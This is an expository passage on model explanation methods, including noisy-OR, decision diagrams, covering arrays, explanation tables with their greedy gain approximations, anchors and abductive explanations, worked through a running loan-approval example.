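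Another option is to replace the model with a simpler one that has a shortcut for calculating scores. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) fit an approximate model made of small linked arrays of numbers and calculate its scores exactly. They report that this is 25 to 1,000 times as fast as a sampling method with comparable accuracy. If the approximation is within ε of the original model for every subset of inputs, each Shapley value is within 2ε of the original's. But checking this condition directly would mean going through all 2ⁿ subsets, which the method is meant to avoid.

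### Noisy-OR

One can describe a large table with a few numbers if its cells follow a rule. The best-known rule for tables of causes and effects is called noisy-OR. It assumes that each cause, when present, produces the effect with some probability of its own, and that the causes succeed or fail independently of each other. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails and nothing outside the table produces the effect either. Thus

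P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × Π(1 − pᵢ),

where the product runs over the causes that are present, pᵢ is the probability that cause i succeeds, and p₀ is the probability that the effect occurs without any of the listed causes.

For example, suppose p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.5. With both causes present, the probability that both fail is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the probability of the effect is 0.9. The table's four entries are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. This method takes three numbers instead of four for two causes, and 21 instead of 1,048,576 for 20 causes.

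*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) compares the rule with a plant pathologist's judgements about diseases of apple trees. The pathologist had estimated the probability of late-season growth for all eight combinations of late pruning, late fertilizing and a warm autumn. It was 0.1 with none of these, 0.6 after a warm autumn alone, 0.8 after late pruning alone, and 0.9 after both. The estimates for single causes already include the background probability of 0.1, so Henrion first divides that out, which gives a warm autumn a strength of 1 − 0.4/0.9 = 0.56. For a warm autumn with late pruning, the rule gives 0.91, very close to the pathologist's 0.9. In another of Henrion's tables, five numbers replaced 18, and the largest error was 0.15.

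A similar rule for effects that come in degrees assumes that the effect is as severe as the worst that any one cause would produce alone. Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (2013), in *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks*, used it in a medical network of 448 variables, where diseases could be absent, mild, moderate or severe. If an effect and its five causes each have four levels, the full table needs 3 × 4⁵ = 3,072 numbers, but the rule needs only 60.

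These savings apply to the numbers that people have to supply. *A New Look at Causal Independence* (2013) points out that a program's calculations are no faster if it uses those numbers to rebuild the full table.

Noisy-OR also rules out many of the patterns people look for in a table. A cause can never make the effect less likely, two causes can't cancel each other out, and two conditions that do nothing separately can't produce the effect together. Each cause multiplies the probability that the effect is absent by a fixed number, whatever other causes are present. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) accepts noisy-OR as a good approximation for diseases and symptoms, but concedes that real causes probably interact.

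The approximation is poor for the loan model. High debt lowers the chance of approval, so one must treat low debt as the cause. An applicant with no job, high debt and no guarantor has a probability of 0.05, which gives p₀. A job alone raises this to 0.30, low debt alone to 0.20, and a guarantor alone to 0.40. From these four numbers, noisy-OR predicts the other four:

| Applicant has | Noisy-OR | Loan model |
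|---|---|---|
| Job and low debt | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Job and guarantor | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Low debt and guarantor | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.63 | 0.90 |

### Merging rows

A table can also shrink if some factors stop mattering once others have certain values. In the loan model, an applicant with no job and a guarantor has a probability of 0.40 whether debt is high or low, so two rows of the full table can become one, (0, *, 1), without losing information. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013) calls this context-specific independence, because the outcome is independent of debt when the applicant has no job and a guarantor, but not in general. In the paper's example, two of three factors stop mattering when the third is true, so five rows replace eight.

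Such tables can be stored as trees. A tree for the loan model first splits on whether the applicant has a job. For applicants without a job, it then splits on whether they have a guarantor, and it splits on debt only if they don't. For applicants with a job, it splits on both guarantor and debt. This tree has seven leaves, while the full table has eight cells.

The tree's size depends on the order of its questions. If the first question were about debt, the two applicants with a probability of 0.40 would be on different branches, and the tree would need all eight leaves. Boutilier and colleagues note that even the best tree can be exponentially larger than a description that groups rows by arbitrary logical conditions.

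A decision diagram is more flexible than a tree because its branches can rejoin. In the loan model, job-holders with low debt and no guarantor have the same probability, 0.80, as those with high debt and a guarantor. A diagram can merge these two rows, unlike a tree, so it has six endpoints, one for each distinct probability. The savings can be far greater in larger tables. Suppose a model approves applicants who have an odd number of 20 attributes. A tree has to test every attribute on every branch, so it has 1,048,576 leaves. A diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so it needs 39 tests. Diagrams of yes-or-no functions also provide a faster way to calculate exact averages if the inputs are independent.

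Merging rows loses no information only if their probabilities are exactly equal. A logistic regression with 20 different weights may give a different probability for every combination of inputs, so neither a tree nor a diagram would shrink the table. One could merge rows that are nearly equal, but that would ignore any difference between them.

Noisy-OR makes almost the opposite assumption. If low debt raises the probability for one group of applicants, it must do so for every group that isn't already certain of approval. This excludes the merged row at 0.40. Neither assumption follows from the size of the table, so each needs checking against cells that were not used to fit the rule. Methods that assume most interactions are zero need the same check.

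### Covering arrays

Software testers have a similar problem, since they can't try every combination of settings. They often use a covering array, a small set of test runs in which every combination of values of any t settings occurs at least once. For three yes-or-no settings and t = 2, four runs are enough: 000, 011, 101 and 110. All four combinations of values appear for any two of the settings.

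With 20 yes-or-no factors and t = 3, there are 1,140 ways to choose three factors and eight combinations of values for each, which makes 9,120 value combinations to cover. Each run covers 1,140 of them, one for each choice of three factors. Mathematicians have long known an array that covers all 9,120 in 18 runs, while the full table would need over a million. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, proved that 17 runs are too few, partly through a computer search that took almost 512 days.

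This is useful for testing because most known software failures depend on only a few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reviewed earlier research on 109 recalls of medical devices and found that testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and that no flaw needed more than four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Testing all pairs was less effective on software for a NASA spacecraft, where it revealed over 80% of the bugs in some components but only about half in others. In *Our Research Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a maximum of six conditions across thousands of failure reports.

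Only 109 of the 342 device recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and an older NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, describes the data as "certainly not conclusive". People can also report only the failures they encounter. A failure that needs ten particular yes-or-no settings would occur in about one in a thousand random runs, so it could easily go unnoticed. Programmers write most conditions in ordinary software by hand, but a trained model may combine hundreds of inputs for every output, so the limit of six may not apply to it.

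Some of the researchers have nevertheless adapted the approach to explain classifiers. When a test fails, engineers look for combinations of settings that occur in failed runs but not in successful ones. *Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2020) uses the same method to explain why a program might classify a tortoise as a reptile. In a database of animals with 16 attributes, no single attribute or pair of attributes set the tortoise apart from all non-reptiles, but several sets of three did, such as having four legs, no teeth and not living in water. These combinations, drawn from the database, justify the label, but the researchers did not test whether any classifier uses them. There are also 560 ways to choose three of the tortoise's attributes, so in a small database a few might be unique to reptiles by chance.

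If three particular settings always crash a program, a covering array can reveal the fault with one run that contains them. Estimating a probability takes many runs. In the 18-run array, each combination of three values occurs 2.25 times on average. If the model returns only approvals and denials, and the true approval probability is 0.5, an estimate from two runs has a standard error of 0.35. The other 17 factors also vary from run to run, and 18 runs are far too few to average out their effects.

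Runs that cover every pair of input values can still give a misleading picture of an input's effect, even if the model returns exact probabilities. For the loan model, the four runs above give 0.20, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.30. The average is 0.60 with a job and 0.30 without, a difference of 0.30. The other four cells of the full table, 001, 010, 100 and 111, also cover every pair of values, but give a difference of 0.58. With all eight cells weighted equally, the difference is 0.44.

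Both sets are balanced, since each pair of values occurs exactly once, but debt and guarantor interact. In the first set, the applicants with jobs have either high debt or a guarantor but not both, while those without jobs have both or neither. Comparing these two groups therefore mixes the effect of a job with the interaction between debt and guarantor, and no analysis of the same four runs can separate them.

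## How an explanation table selects a few overlapping patterns

An explanation table is smaller than a full table because it lists only a few patterns, chosen so that together they give as much information as possible about an outcome. *Interpretable and Informative Explanations of Outcomes* (El Gebaly, Agrawal and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method for databases whose records have several attributes and a yes-or-no outcome.

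Their example is an athlete's exercise log with 14 sessions. It lists the day, the time of day, the meal beforehand, and whether the athlete met a goal. The athlete met it in seven sessions, none of them among the five on Saturdays. The explanation table begins with these two rows:

| Day | Time | Meal | Sessions | Share with goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| * | * | * | 14 | 0.50 |
| Saturday | * | * | 5 | 0 |

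The fourth column is the pattern's *support*, the number of records that match it, and the last column is its outcome rate. Unlike the cells of a full table, patterns can overlap, so a Saturday session counts towards both rows.

El Gebaly's doctoral thesis, *Analytics for Everyone* (2018), sets three requirements for such a table. It must let people recover the outcomes with measurable accuracy, its rows must describe meaningful groups, and a computer must be able to produce it quickly. The patterns may overlap because real groups often do. For example, some of a government's managers work in its health ministry, so they belong to both the group of managers and the group of health ministry staff.

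El Gebaly illustrates what "recover" means with public salaries in the Canadian province of Alberta, where the outcome is whether someone earned more than $150,000. Suppose the outcome column is lost. A row showing that none of the 1,754 records for one grade of manager had a high salary would help to recover it. Adding a row for the 1,014 of those records that are from 2015 would not help further, because the first row already covers them. But a row about 626 engineers, none with a high salary, would still be useful. The value of a row therefore depends on which other rows are already in the table.

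### Estimating outcomes from the patterns

Measuring how informative a table is requires a rule for estimating each record's outcome from it. El Gebaly and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy. They choose the most even set of probabilities that agrees with the rates in the table, and so assume nothing beyond those rates. If the only row is the overall rate of 0.50, every session gets an estimate of 0.50.

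The Saturday row changes the estimate for the five Saturday sessions to 0. It also changes the estimate for each of the nine other sessions to 7/9, or 0.78, because the first row still requires seven successes in total, and these must now all come from those nine sessions.

If patterns overlap only partly, finding the estimates requires a procedure called iterative scaling. *Scalable Informative Rule Mining* (Feng, 2016) gives an example that estimates the delays of 14 flights. The average delay is 10.4 minutes overall and 15.3 for the four flights to London, so the ten other flights get an estimate of 8.4. A third row gives an average of 18 minutes for the two Friday flights, one of which went to London. Their estimates, 15.3 and 8.4, add up to 23.7 instead of 36, so iterative scaling multiplies both by 1.52. This makes the London total too high. Scaling down the London flights then makes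 the Friday total too low, and the procedure keeps cycling through the rows until the estimates match all the averages.

The final estimated delay is 22.4 minutes for the Friday flight to London, 13.6 for the other Friday flight, 12.9 for each of the other London flights, and 7.8 for each of the rest. Flying on a Friday multiplies the 7.8-minute estimate by about 1.74, and flying to London multiplies it by about 1.65. Both multipliers apply to the Friday flight to London, whose actual delay was 20 minutes.

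When outcomes are yes or no, each pattern multiplies the odds for the records it matches by a fixed factor, which is the same as adding a term to their log-odds. The estimates are therefore those of a logistic regression with one input per pattern. Two overlapping patterns have no interaction on the log-odds scale unless another row in the table covers their overlap.

### Measuring what is missing

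El Gebaly and colleagues measure the remaining error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single record with a known outcome, it equals ln(1/q), where q is the estimated probability of that outcome. The error is 0 if the estimate was certain and correct (q = 1), is ln 2, or about 0.69, if q = 0.50, and grows without limit as q approaches 0.

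With only the overall rate, each of the 14 sessions has an error of ln 2, so the total divergence is 14 ln 2 = 9.70. After the Saturday row, the five Saturday sessions have no error. For the other nine, seven successes and two failures, the total is

7 ln(9/7) + 2 ln(9/2) = 1.76 + 3.01 = 4.77.

The Saturday row therefore reduces the divergence by 4.94, which is its *information gain*. Most of the remaining error comes from the two failures on other days, each of which had an estimated probability of only 2/9.

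### Choosing the rows

The best table of a given length is the one with the lowest divergence, but it is hard to find. *Portable In-Browser Data Cube Exploration* (El Gebaly, Golab and Lin, 2017) uses another log with 14 records, of food in smart refrigerators. Its three factors are the item, the season and the location, and the outcome is whether the food expired before anyone ate it. Even this small log has 70 possible patterns, and 52,394 ways to choose three of them to go with the overall rate. El Gebaly and colleagues proved in 2014 that finding the best table is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset.

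A greedy algorithm builds the table. It starts with the overall rate, adds the pattern with the highest gain, updates all the estimates, and repeats until the table has the number of rows the user asked for. This can miss patterns that are informative only in combination, as with parity functions.

Calculating the exact gain of a candidate would mean running iterative scaling for each one. To avoid this, the algorithm uses an approximation. If a pattern matches n records, k of them have the outcome, and their current estimates add up to e, then

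gain ≈ k ln(k/e) + (n − k) ln((n − k)/(n − e)).

A term is zero if its count, k or n − k, is zero. For Saturday, n = 5, k = 0 and e = 2.5, so the approximate gain is 5 ln 2 = 3.47, but the true gain is 4.94. *Informative Summarization of Numeric Data* (Vollmer, Golab and colleagues, 2019) explains that the formula assumes a new pattern changes the estimates only for the records it matches. In the exercise log, the estimates for the nine other sessions also improve, rising from 0.50 to 7/9, and their total error falls from 9 ln 2 = 6.24 to 4.77. The formula leaves out this reduction of 1.47, which is the difference between the true and approximate gains.

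The shortfall can differ between patterns, which affects their ranking. In the loan population from the first section, the patterns (1, *, *) and (0, *, *) carry the same information because, given the overall approval rate, the rate for people with jobs determines the rate for people without, and vice versa. Either pattern would reduce the divergence by 171.8. But the formula counts only the improvement within the pattern, so it gives 66.5 for the first and 105.3 for the second.

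The formula also assumes that all records in a pattern had the same estimate beforehand. In the refrigerator log, half the items expired, but none of the five chocolates did, so the first two rows have the same counts as in the exercise log. El Gebaly, Golab and Lin list the winter house as their third row, where three of the four items expired and the fourth was a chocolate. The chocolate already had a lower estimate than the other three items, but the formula does not account for this difference and gives a gain of 0.24 instead of the true 0.95.

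By either calculation, however, a pattern for juice has a higher gain than the winter house. Its approximate gain is 1.50 and its true gain is 1.75, although it matches only one carton, which did not expire. The gain rises with the number of records and with how surprising they are, so one unexpected record can outrank a broader but weaker regularity. People may not find such a row useful, and it may be due to chance.

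### How many rows to keep

The user decides when to stop adding patterns to an explanation table. Mampaey, Vreeken and Tatti (2012), in *Summarizing Data Succinctly with the Most Informative Itemsets*, similarly use maximum entropy to find items that occur together in records, such as pasta and tomatoes in shopping baskets, but their algorithm can set the number of patterns automatically. Under one of its two criteria, the Bayesian Information Criterion, the algorithm adds a pattern only if it improves the fit enough to justify a more complicated model.

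In its usual form, this criterion requires each new pattern to have a gain of at least half the logarithm of the number of records. For 14 records, the threshold is 1.32. The Saturday row (4.94) and the juice row (1.75) pass, but the winter house (0.95) does not. For a million records, the threshold would be only 6.9, so many more patterns could pass.

Such a threshold does not account for how many patterns the algorithm tried. If someone randomly shuffled the outcomes in the exercise log, all five Saturday sessions would be failures about one time in 95. That looks like fairly strong evidence if one already suspected Saturdays, but it is weaker if a program picked Saturday after comparing dozens of patterns. Checking the selected rows on new records would help, because chance patterns would usually not recur.

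### Flashlight and Laserlight

The greedy algorithm still has to calculate a gain for every candidate each time it adds a row. One dataset that El Gebaly and colleagues used has 78 million patterns. Their first algorithm for reducing this work, Flashlight, draws a small random sample of records each time and considers only patterns that match at least one record in the sample.

A record with three factors matches 2³ = 8 patterns, since each factor can keep its value or become a wildcard. Suppose Flashlight draws two records from the refrigerator log, one for chocolate in summer at the summer house and one for chocolate in winter at the office. The records share two patterns, (*, *, *) and (Chocolate, *, *), so there are 14 candidates instead of 70. With 16 sampled records and eight factors, there are at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates, however many records the database has.

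Flashlight then computes the support and outcome rate of each candidate across the whole database. It pairs every sampled record with every record in the database and finds each pair's *lowest common ancestor*, the pattern that keeps the values the two records share and has wildcards elsewhere. For example, the first chocolate and a carton of milk kept at the winter house in summer have the ancestor (*, Summer, *). Many pairs have the same ancestor, so the algorithm first adds up their counts and outcomes. It then adds each ancestor's totals to those of all the more general patterns that cover it.

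These totals count some records more than once. In the example, both sampled records are chocolates, so each of the five chocolates in the log contributes two pairs to the pattern (Chocolate, *, *), for a total of ten. Dividing by two, the number of sampled records that match the pattern, gives the correct support of five. Only one sampled record matches (*, Summer, *), so its total of four is already correct. The same division corrects the number of records with the outcome. The sample limits which patterns Flashlight considers, but their counts are exact.

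A sample of 16 records has an 81% chance of including at least one match for a pattern that covers a tenth of the database. For a pattern that covers a hundredth, the chance is 15%. Flashlight can therefore miss small groups, even if their outcomes are very unusual. It draws a new sample for each row, so it may still find them later.

Laserlight, the second algorithm, pairs the sampled records only with each other and uses their lowest common ancestors as the candidates, without going through all the more general patterns. With the two chocolates, (Chocolate, *, *) would be a candidate but (*, Summer, *) would not. This makes a larger sample practical, although the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. Counts from these pairs need the same division as before. They then describe only the sample, and scaling them up to estimate the support in the whole database introduces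 sampling error.

### Tests and comparisons

El Gebaly and colleagues tested these algorithms on three datasets. In Upgrade, a set of airline tickets, the outcome is whether the passenger got an upgrade. In Adult, which comes from the US census, the outcome is whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Income, the largest, has 78 million patterns. In El Gebaly's thesis, the tables have 50 rows for Upgrade and Adult and 20 for Income. El Gebaly reports that sampling produced tables of similar quality to those from an exhaustive search in much less time.

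The number of factors can affect running time more than the number of records does. In *Putting Things into Context*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2021) applied the method to about 2,600 basketball records with 84 columns. The method took 30 seconds even with a sample of 16 records, so they reduced the data to 20 columns. Their own algorithm, which borrows the idea of lowest common ancestors, was slower with a sample of 16 but about 50 times faster with a sample of 512.

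A decision tree is an alternative in which each leaf is a group of records with an outcome rate. Every record belongs to exactly one leaf, so the groups cannot overlap. In the refrigerator log, a tree that first splits on whether an item is chocolate would divide the items in the winter house between two branches, so no leaf could describe everything kept there. Trees can also have many leaves. Vollmer and colleagues trained one on sensor data from a building to tell when rooms were occupied, and it had more than 50.

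SURPRISE, an earlier method by Sunita Sarawagi, is more similar to explanation tables. It helps an analyst explore a database by pointing out groups that differ from what the analyst would expect from the figures already seen. El Gebaly and colleagues compared explanation tables with decision trees and SURPRISE by how much information each gave about the outcome. Explanation tables generally did well, but SURPRISE did better in some cases. This can happen because neither the greedy search nor the approximate gain guarantees the best table.

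The comparison uses information gain, which explanation tables are designed to maximise, so it favours them to some extent. A decision tree is usually meant to predict new cases, and its makers judge it by its accuracy on records it was not trained on. The tests also didn't measure whether people understood one format better than another.

### Larger databases and numeric data

Later researchers made the method faster and extended it to other kinds of data. *Scalable Informative Rule Mining* (Feng, Golab and Srivastava, 2017) presents SIRUM, a system that spreads the calculations over many computers and can add several rows in each round. It was up to ten times as fast as earlier methods on real datasets. *Explanation Tables* (El Gebaly, Feng and colleagues, 2018) restates the general method. The refrigerator example comes from a version that runs entirely in a web browser and lets people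 explore around ten million records, with responses in under a second. It first shows a short explanation table, and users can then break down any row by further factors.

SIRUM also allows numeric outcomes, such as the flight delays above. One use Feng suggests is finding errors in data. The outcome can be whether a record has a missing value, and the table then shows where missing values are concentrated. In a small sample of news events, for example, information about one of the parties was missing from a third of all records, but from both records in one group.

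The original method handles numeric factors poorly because a pattern can only fix a factor at a single value or leave it open. Vollmer and colleagues developed LENS, which also allows ranges. In their building data, rooms were occupied in 23.1% of the 20,560 records. An ordinary explanation table needed separate rows for Saturday and Sunday to show that nobody was there at weekends. LENS instead found one pattern for weekdays with light readings between 356 and 1,697. This pattern matched 4,911 records, and rooms were occupied in 96.27% of them.

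Allowing ranges greatly increases the number of patterns. A factor with 100 ordered values has 4,950 ranges that cover at least two of them. LENS avoids trying them all by first searching for informative patterns with single values and wildcards, then expanding the single values into longer and longer ranges. Dividing the factors into bands beforehand would be simpler, but fixed bands might not include a useful range such as Monday to Friday.

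LENS also handles outcomes with more than two values, such as which of several people is in a room. Each row gives the rate of only one outcome, so LENS estimates a row's gain as if the other outcomes kept their relative proportions. If Ann's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, everyone else's is halved. This works well if nothing else is known, but it would be inaccurate if most of Ann's increase came from a drop in one colleague's probability.

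### Are the tables readable?

Li and colleagues used explanation tables to investigate why the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, won 73 games in the 2015–16 season but only 47 in 2012–13. Their data covered individual players' performances in each game. Explanation tables could not use numbers directly, so the researchers first divided the numeric columns into bands. Some of the first 20 patterns combined as many as six conditions, such as bands for playing time, shooting accuracy and the visiting team's points. Li and colleagues found the results hard to read because there were too many conditions and because all the patterns had to be interpreted together, as the method maximises their combined information.

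The patterns have many conditions partly because the data has 20 columns, many of them closely related measures of the same performance, which give many ways to describe almost the same group. The gain also does not penalise extra conditions, so a six-condition pattern is chosen over a two-condition one if it is even slightly more informative. A user could limit the number of conditions but would lose some information. The 20 graduate students in Li and colleagues' study rated other explanations, so the complaint about these 20 patterns is the researchers' own judgement.

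The point about reading the rows together applies even to short tables. In the refrigerator log, the row for the winter house has an outcome rate of 0.75, which by itself means that food there expired somewhat more often than average. A reader who also looked at the chocolate row, and knew that one of the four items in the winter house was a chocolate, could conclude that everything else there expired. But the table does not give the number of chocolates in the winter house, so the reader would need the original records.

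A row can mislead readers who compare it only with the overall rate, because the algorithm compares a pattern's outcome rate with the estimates from the rows already in the table. If the overall rate is 0.50, a group with a rate of 0.60 might be included because the earlier rows gave an estimate of 0.80 for it. A column showing the estimate before each row was added would make the reason visible. Feng's flight example includes such estimates for every record, but the finished tables list only the support and the outcome rate.

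Adding a row also doesn't make the earlier rows wrong, since all the rates remain true of the records, but it changes the estimate for cases that match several rows. A table that is easy to read row by row can therefore be difficult to use for predicting a particular case. In the flight example, readers would have to do the iterative scaling in their heads to get 22.4 minutes for the Friday flight to London.

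### Predictions instead of observed outcomes

El Gebaly and colleagues designed explanation tables for records of actual outcomes. To describe a model, one can replace the outcome column with the model's predictions for the same records. The calculation stays the same if the model returns only yes-or-no decisions, but if it returns probabilities, these replace the ones and zeros, and the count of records with the outcome becomes an expected count.

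For the loan model and its 1,000 applicants, the greedy algorithm then gives this table if it considers every pattern:

| J | D | G | Applicants | Approval rate | Divergence after adding the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| * | * | * | 1,000 | 0.50 | 257.4 |
| 0 | * | 0 | 300 | 0.075 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0.30 | 42.7 |
| 0 | * | 1 | 100 | 0.40 | 8.3 |

These four rows remove 97% of the initial divergence. The 500 applicants who match only the first row all have jobs. Their estimate is 0.82, but the model gives each of them either 0.80 or 0.90.

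A wildcard doesn't show whether a factor affects the model's output. In the two rows with a wildcard for debt, debt makes no difference to applicants with a guarantor but no job, while the 0.075 for applicants without a guarantor is an average of 0.20 for low debt and 0.05 for high debt. A column with the lowest and highest prediction in each row would show this difference.

When a table summarizes observed outcomes, some of the remaining divergence may be due to chance or to causes that nobody recorded, and a longer table may start to describe chance patterns in the data. When it summarizes a model that always gives the same output for the same inputs, and the factors include all those inputs, the remaining divergence is entirely due to the shortness of the table, and adding enough rows would reduce it to zero. One can also run the model on new cases to test the table's predictions, without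 waiting for new outcomes to occur.

An explanation table uses observational filling, because its outcome rates are averages over the records that match each pattern. If the job column were missing from the factors, a pattern for applicants without a home phone might therefore enter the table, even though the model never reads the phone column. Including all the model's inputs among the factors makes this less likely, but the algorithm selects patterns for how informative they are about the output, whether or not the model uses the inputs they mention.

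The choice of records affects which rows appear, as well as the numbers in them. A group of ten applicants who were treated unusually might be too small to appear in a table based on last year's applications. If an auditor created 500 artificial applications like theirs, the group might appear in the second row. The support would then no longer show how common such applicants are, so the table should include the source of its records.

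## Rules that give the outcome probability for one combination

Several methods look for a short combination of factor values that is enough to explain one decision or one class. An applicant whom the bank has turned down, for example, may need only this and not a summary of the whole model. The result is a pattern with a probability, like a single row of an explanation table. The methods differ in whether the probability is about real outcomes or a model's decisions, and in which cases they count to calculate it.

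Most of these methods explain yes-or-no decisions, so suppose the bank approves every applicant to whom the loan model gives a probability of at least 0.50. It then approves the 500 of the 1,000 applicants who have a job and also have low debt or a guarantor.

### Combinations that occur in only one class

Kuhn and colleagues used one such method, the NIST procedure, to find sets of three features that distinguish the tortoise from every non-reptile in a database. The procedure counts how often each of the tortoise's features occurs among the non-reptiles, then each pair of features, and so on, until it finds combinations that no non-reptile has. Of the non-reptiles, 55.2% have no hair, 79.2% have no feathers, and 2.1% have both four legs and no teeth.

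These percentages are shares of the non-reptiles, P(combination | not a reptile). Someone who asks why the tortoise is a reptile probably wants the reverse, P(reptile | combination). If only reptiles have the combination, the reverse probability is 1 within the database, but it may be based on very few animals. The paper calls its database "Animals with Attributes", but its description and percentages match UCI's *Zoo* (1990), which has 101 animals, five of them reptiles. Three of the five (the pit viper, the sea snake and the slow-worm) have no legs, according to the rows printed in Crowe's *Zoo Animal Classification* (2022). A combination that includes four legs can therefore match at most two reptiles, the tortoise and the tuatara.

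The 96 non-reptiles are also a small sample. If a share p of all such animals had a combination, the chance of finding none with it among 96 would be (1 − p)⁹⁶. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3.1%, so a combination absent from the database could still occur in about 3% of non-reptiles. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3/n when an event has not occurred in n cases.

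The rule assumes a random sample and a combination chosen in advance. The database is not a random sample of animals, since it has 41 mammals but only eight insects, and the method picks out sets of three features because they are absent from other classes in the database. If 50 of the tortoise's 560 sets each occurred in 3% of all non-reptiles, one would expect two or three of them to be missing from the database's 96 non-reptiles by chance.

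Kuhn and colleagues argue that combining the strongest single features would not work as well as the combinations they recommend. Their three strongest features are four legs, no teeth and being at least as big as a cat, and they write that many animals in the database have all three. By their figures, only two non-reptiles have four legs and no teeth, so at most two non-reptiles can have all three features. Even one is enough to support their argument, but the difference between the combinations is small.

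The larger problem is that the method never runs the classifier, so it would give the same explanation for two models that classify the tortoise as a reptile for different reasons. One might do so because of the tortoise's legs and teeth, and the other because the tortoise has a tail and no feathers.

One remedy is to replace the true classes in the database with the classifier's predictions. In this approach, studied in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025), an explanation is a set of the case's feature values such that every sampled case with these values gets the same prediction, and dropping any value would break this condition.

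The probability is again 1, but only over the cases in the sample. In an example from Marques-Silva and colleagues, a classifier has four yes-or-no inputs, and the value of the first is enough to explain one of its predictions when the sample covers seven of the 16 combinations, but the second is also needed when it covers all 16. They call such explanations "optimistic" because more data can show that more inputs are needed. A computer can find one in time proportional to the number of inputs times the number of cases, but finding the smallest is NP-hard.

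### Anchors

If the classifier is available, one can run it on new cases instead of relying on a fixed sample. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, do this to find a rule that "anchors" a prediction, meaning that changes to the other inputs rarely alter it. A rule's *precision* is the share of cases that get the same prediction as the original when the rule's values are fixed and the other inputs vary. Its *coverage* is the share of all cases that the rule applies to. They look for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95.

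Suppose the bank approves an applicant with a job, low debt and no guarantor. For the rule "has a job", one fixes the job entry and draws the debt and guarantor entries together from a random applicant. The bank approves the resulting combination unless it has high debt and no guarantor, which has probability 0.35, so the rule's precision is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. Adding low debt to the rule raises the precision to 1, so the anchor is (1, 0, *). Its coverage is 0.45, since 450 of the 1,000 applicants match it.

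This sampling is interventional filling, applied to decisions instead of probabilities. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines precision over the cases that actually satisfy the rule, which is observational filling. The bank approves 500 of the 600 applicants with jobs, so "has a job" has a precision of 0.83 by this definition. With a threshold of 0.80, the rule would be an anchor under the observational definition but not under the interventional one.

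For most models, nobody can calculate the precision exactly, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling. It starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step. It draws more samples where it is unclear which candidates are best, and it accepts a rule once the lower end of a confidence interval for its precision is above 0.95. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because short rules tend to cover more cases. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing and adapting rules it has already found.

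Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors for three kinds of model on data about incomes, re-arrests and loans. On new records, average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, but average coverage was only between 1.1% and 28.6%. Coverage was lowest for a neural network that predicted re-arrests. A reader can combine several anchors to cover more records. For another model trained on the re-arrest data, the average anchor covered 4.8% of people, and ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half.

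One anchor for the loan data was that the model predicts a bad loan if an applicant's credit score is 649 or lower. The precision of at least 0.95 is how often the model makes this prediction for such applicants, not how often they fail to repay.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict what a model would do, but only when they were very confident. On the income data, students who had seen one anchor answered for 43% of cases and were right every time. With one explanation from LIME, they answered for 89% of cases but were right only 68% of the time. After a second explanation, accuracy was similar, at 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME. On the re-arrest data, however, students were right 96% of the time with two anchors and 73% with two LIME explanations. Anchors may help mainly because readers can tell when a rule does not apply.

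Anchors become long when a decision is close. One model estimated a 57% chance that a man earned over $50,000, and his anchor needed nine of his twelve attributes. Almost any change would have altered the prediction, so the rule revealed little else about the model.

### Explanations that guarantee the decision

An *abductive explanation*, also called a sufficient reason, allows no exceptions. It is a set of the case's values that forces the model's decision whatever values the other inputs take. In symbols, a set of factors S is sufficient for case x if

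f(x_S, z) = f(x) for every possible z,

where x_S is the case's own values for the factors in S, and z is any combination of values for the rest. No population is involved, so rare combinations count as much as common ones, and so do combinations that nobody has. Researchers also require that the set contain nothing superfluous.

For example, the bank denies an applicant with no job, high debt and no guarantor. Having no job is sufficient for denial, because the bank denies everyone without a job. High debt and no guarantor are together also sufficient, even for someone with a job. Removing any condition from either explanation would make it insufficient, but the first explanation is shorter.

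Programs usually find such an explanation by starting with all the case's values, checking them one by one, and dropping each value that the guarantee does not need. The result depends on the order in which the program checks the values. If it drops the job entry first, it ends with "high debt" and "no guarantor". If it starts with debt, it ends with only "no job".

The guarantee covers only the decision, so the probability behind it can still vary. Among applicants without jobs, the loan model's probability of approval ranges from 0.05 to 0.40. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) therefore also lets users set a minimum level of confidence for the worst case. For an applicant with a job, low debt and a guarantor, the model's probability of approval is 0.90. A job and low debt guarantee at least 0.80, as do a job and a guarantor. If the user sets the minimum at 0.85, the explanation must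 include all three values.

The smallest explanation is easy to find if the model only adds up separate contributions from its inputs. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) finds such explanations for linear models that can decline to decide when a score is near the boundary. For an approved case, its algorithm calculates how far each input could lower the score if it varied freely. It then finds the smallest possible explanation by fixing inputs, starting with those that could lower the score most, until the rest together could not bring it below the approval threshold.

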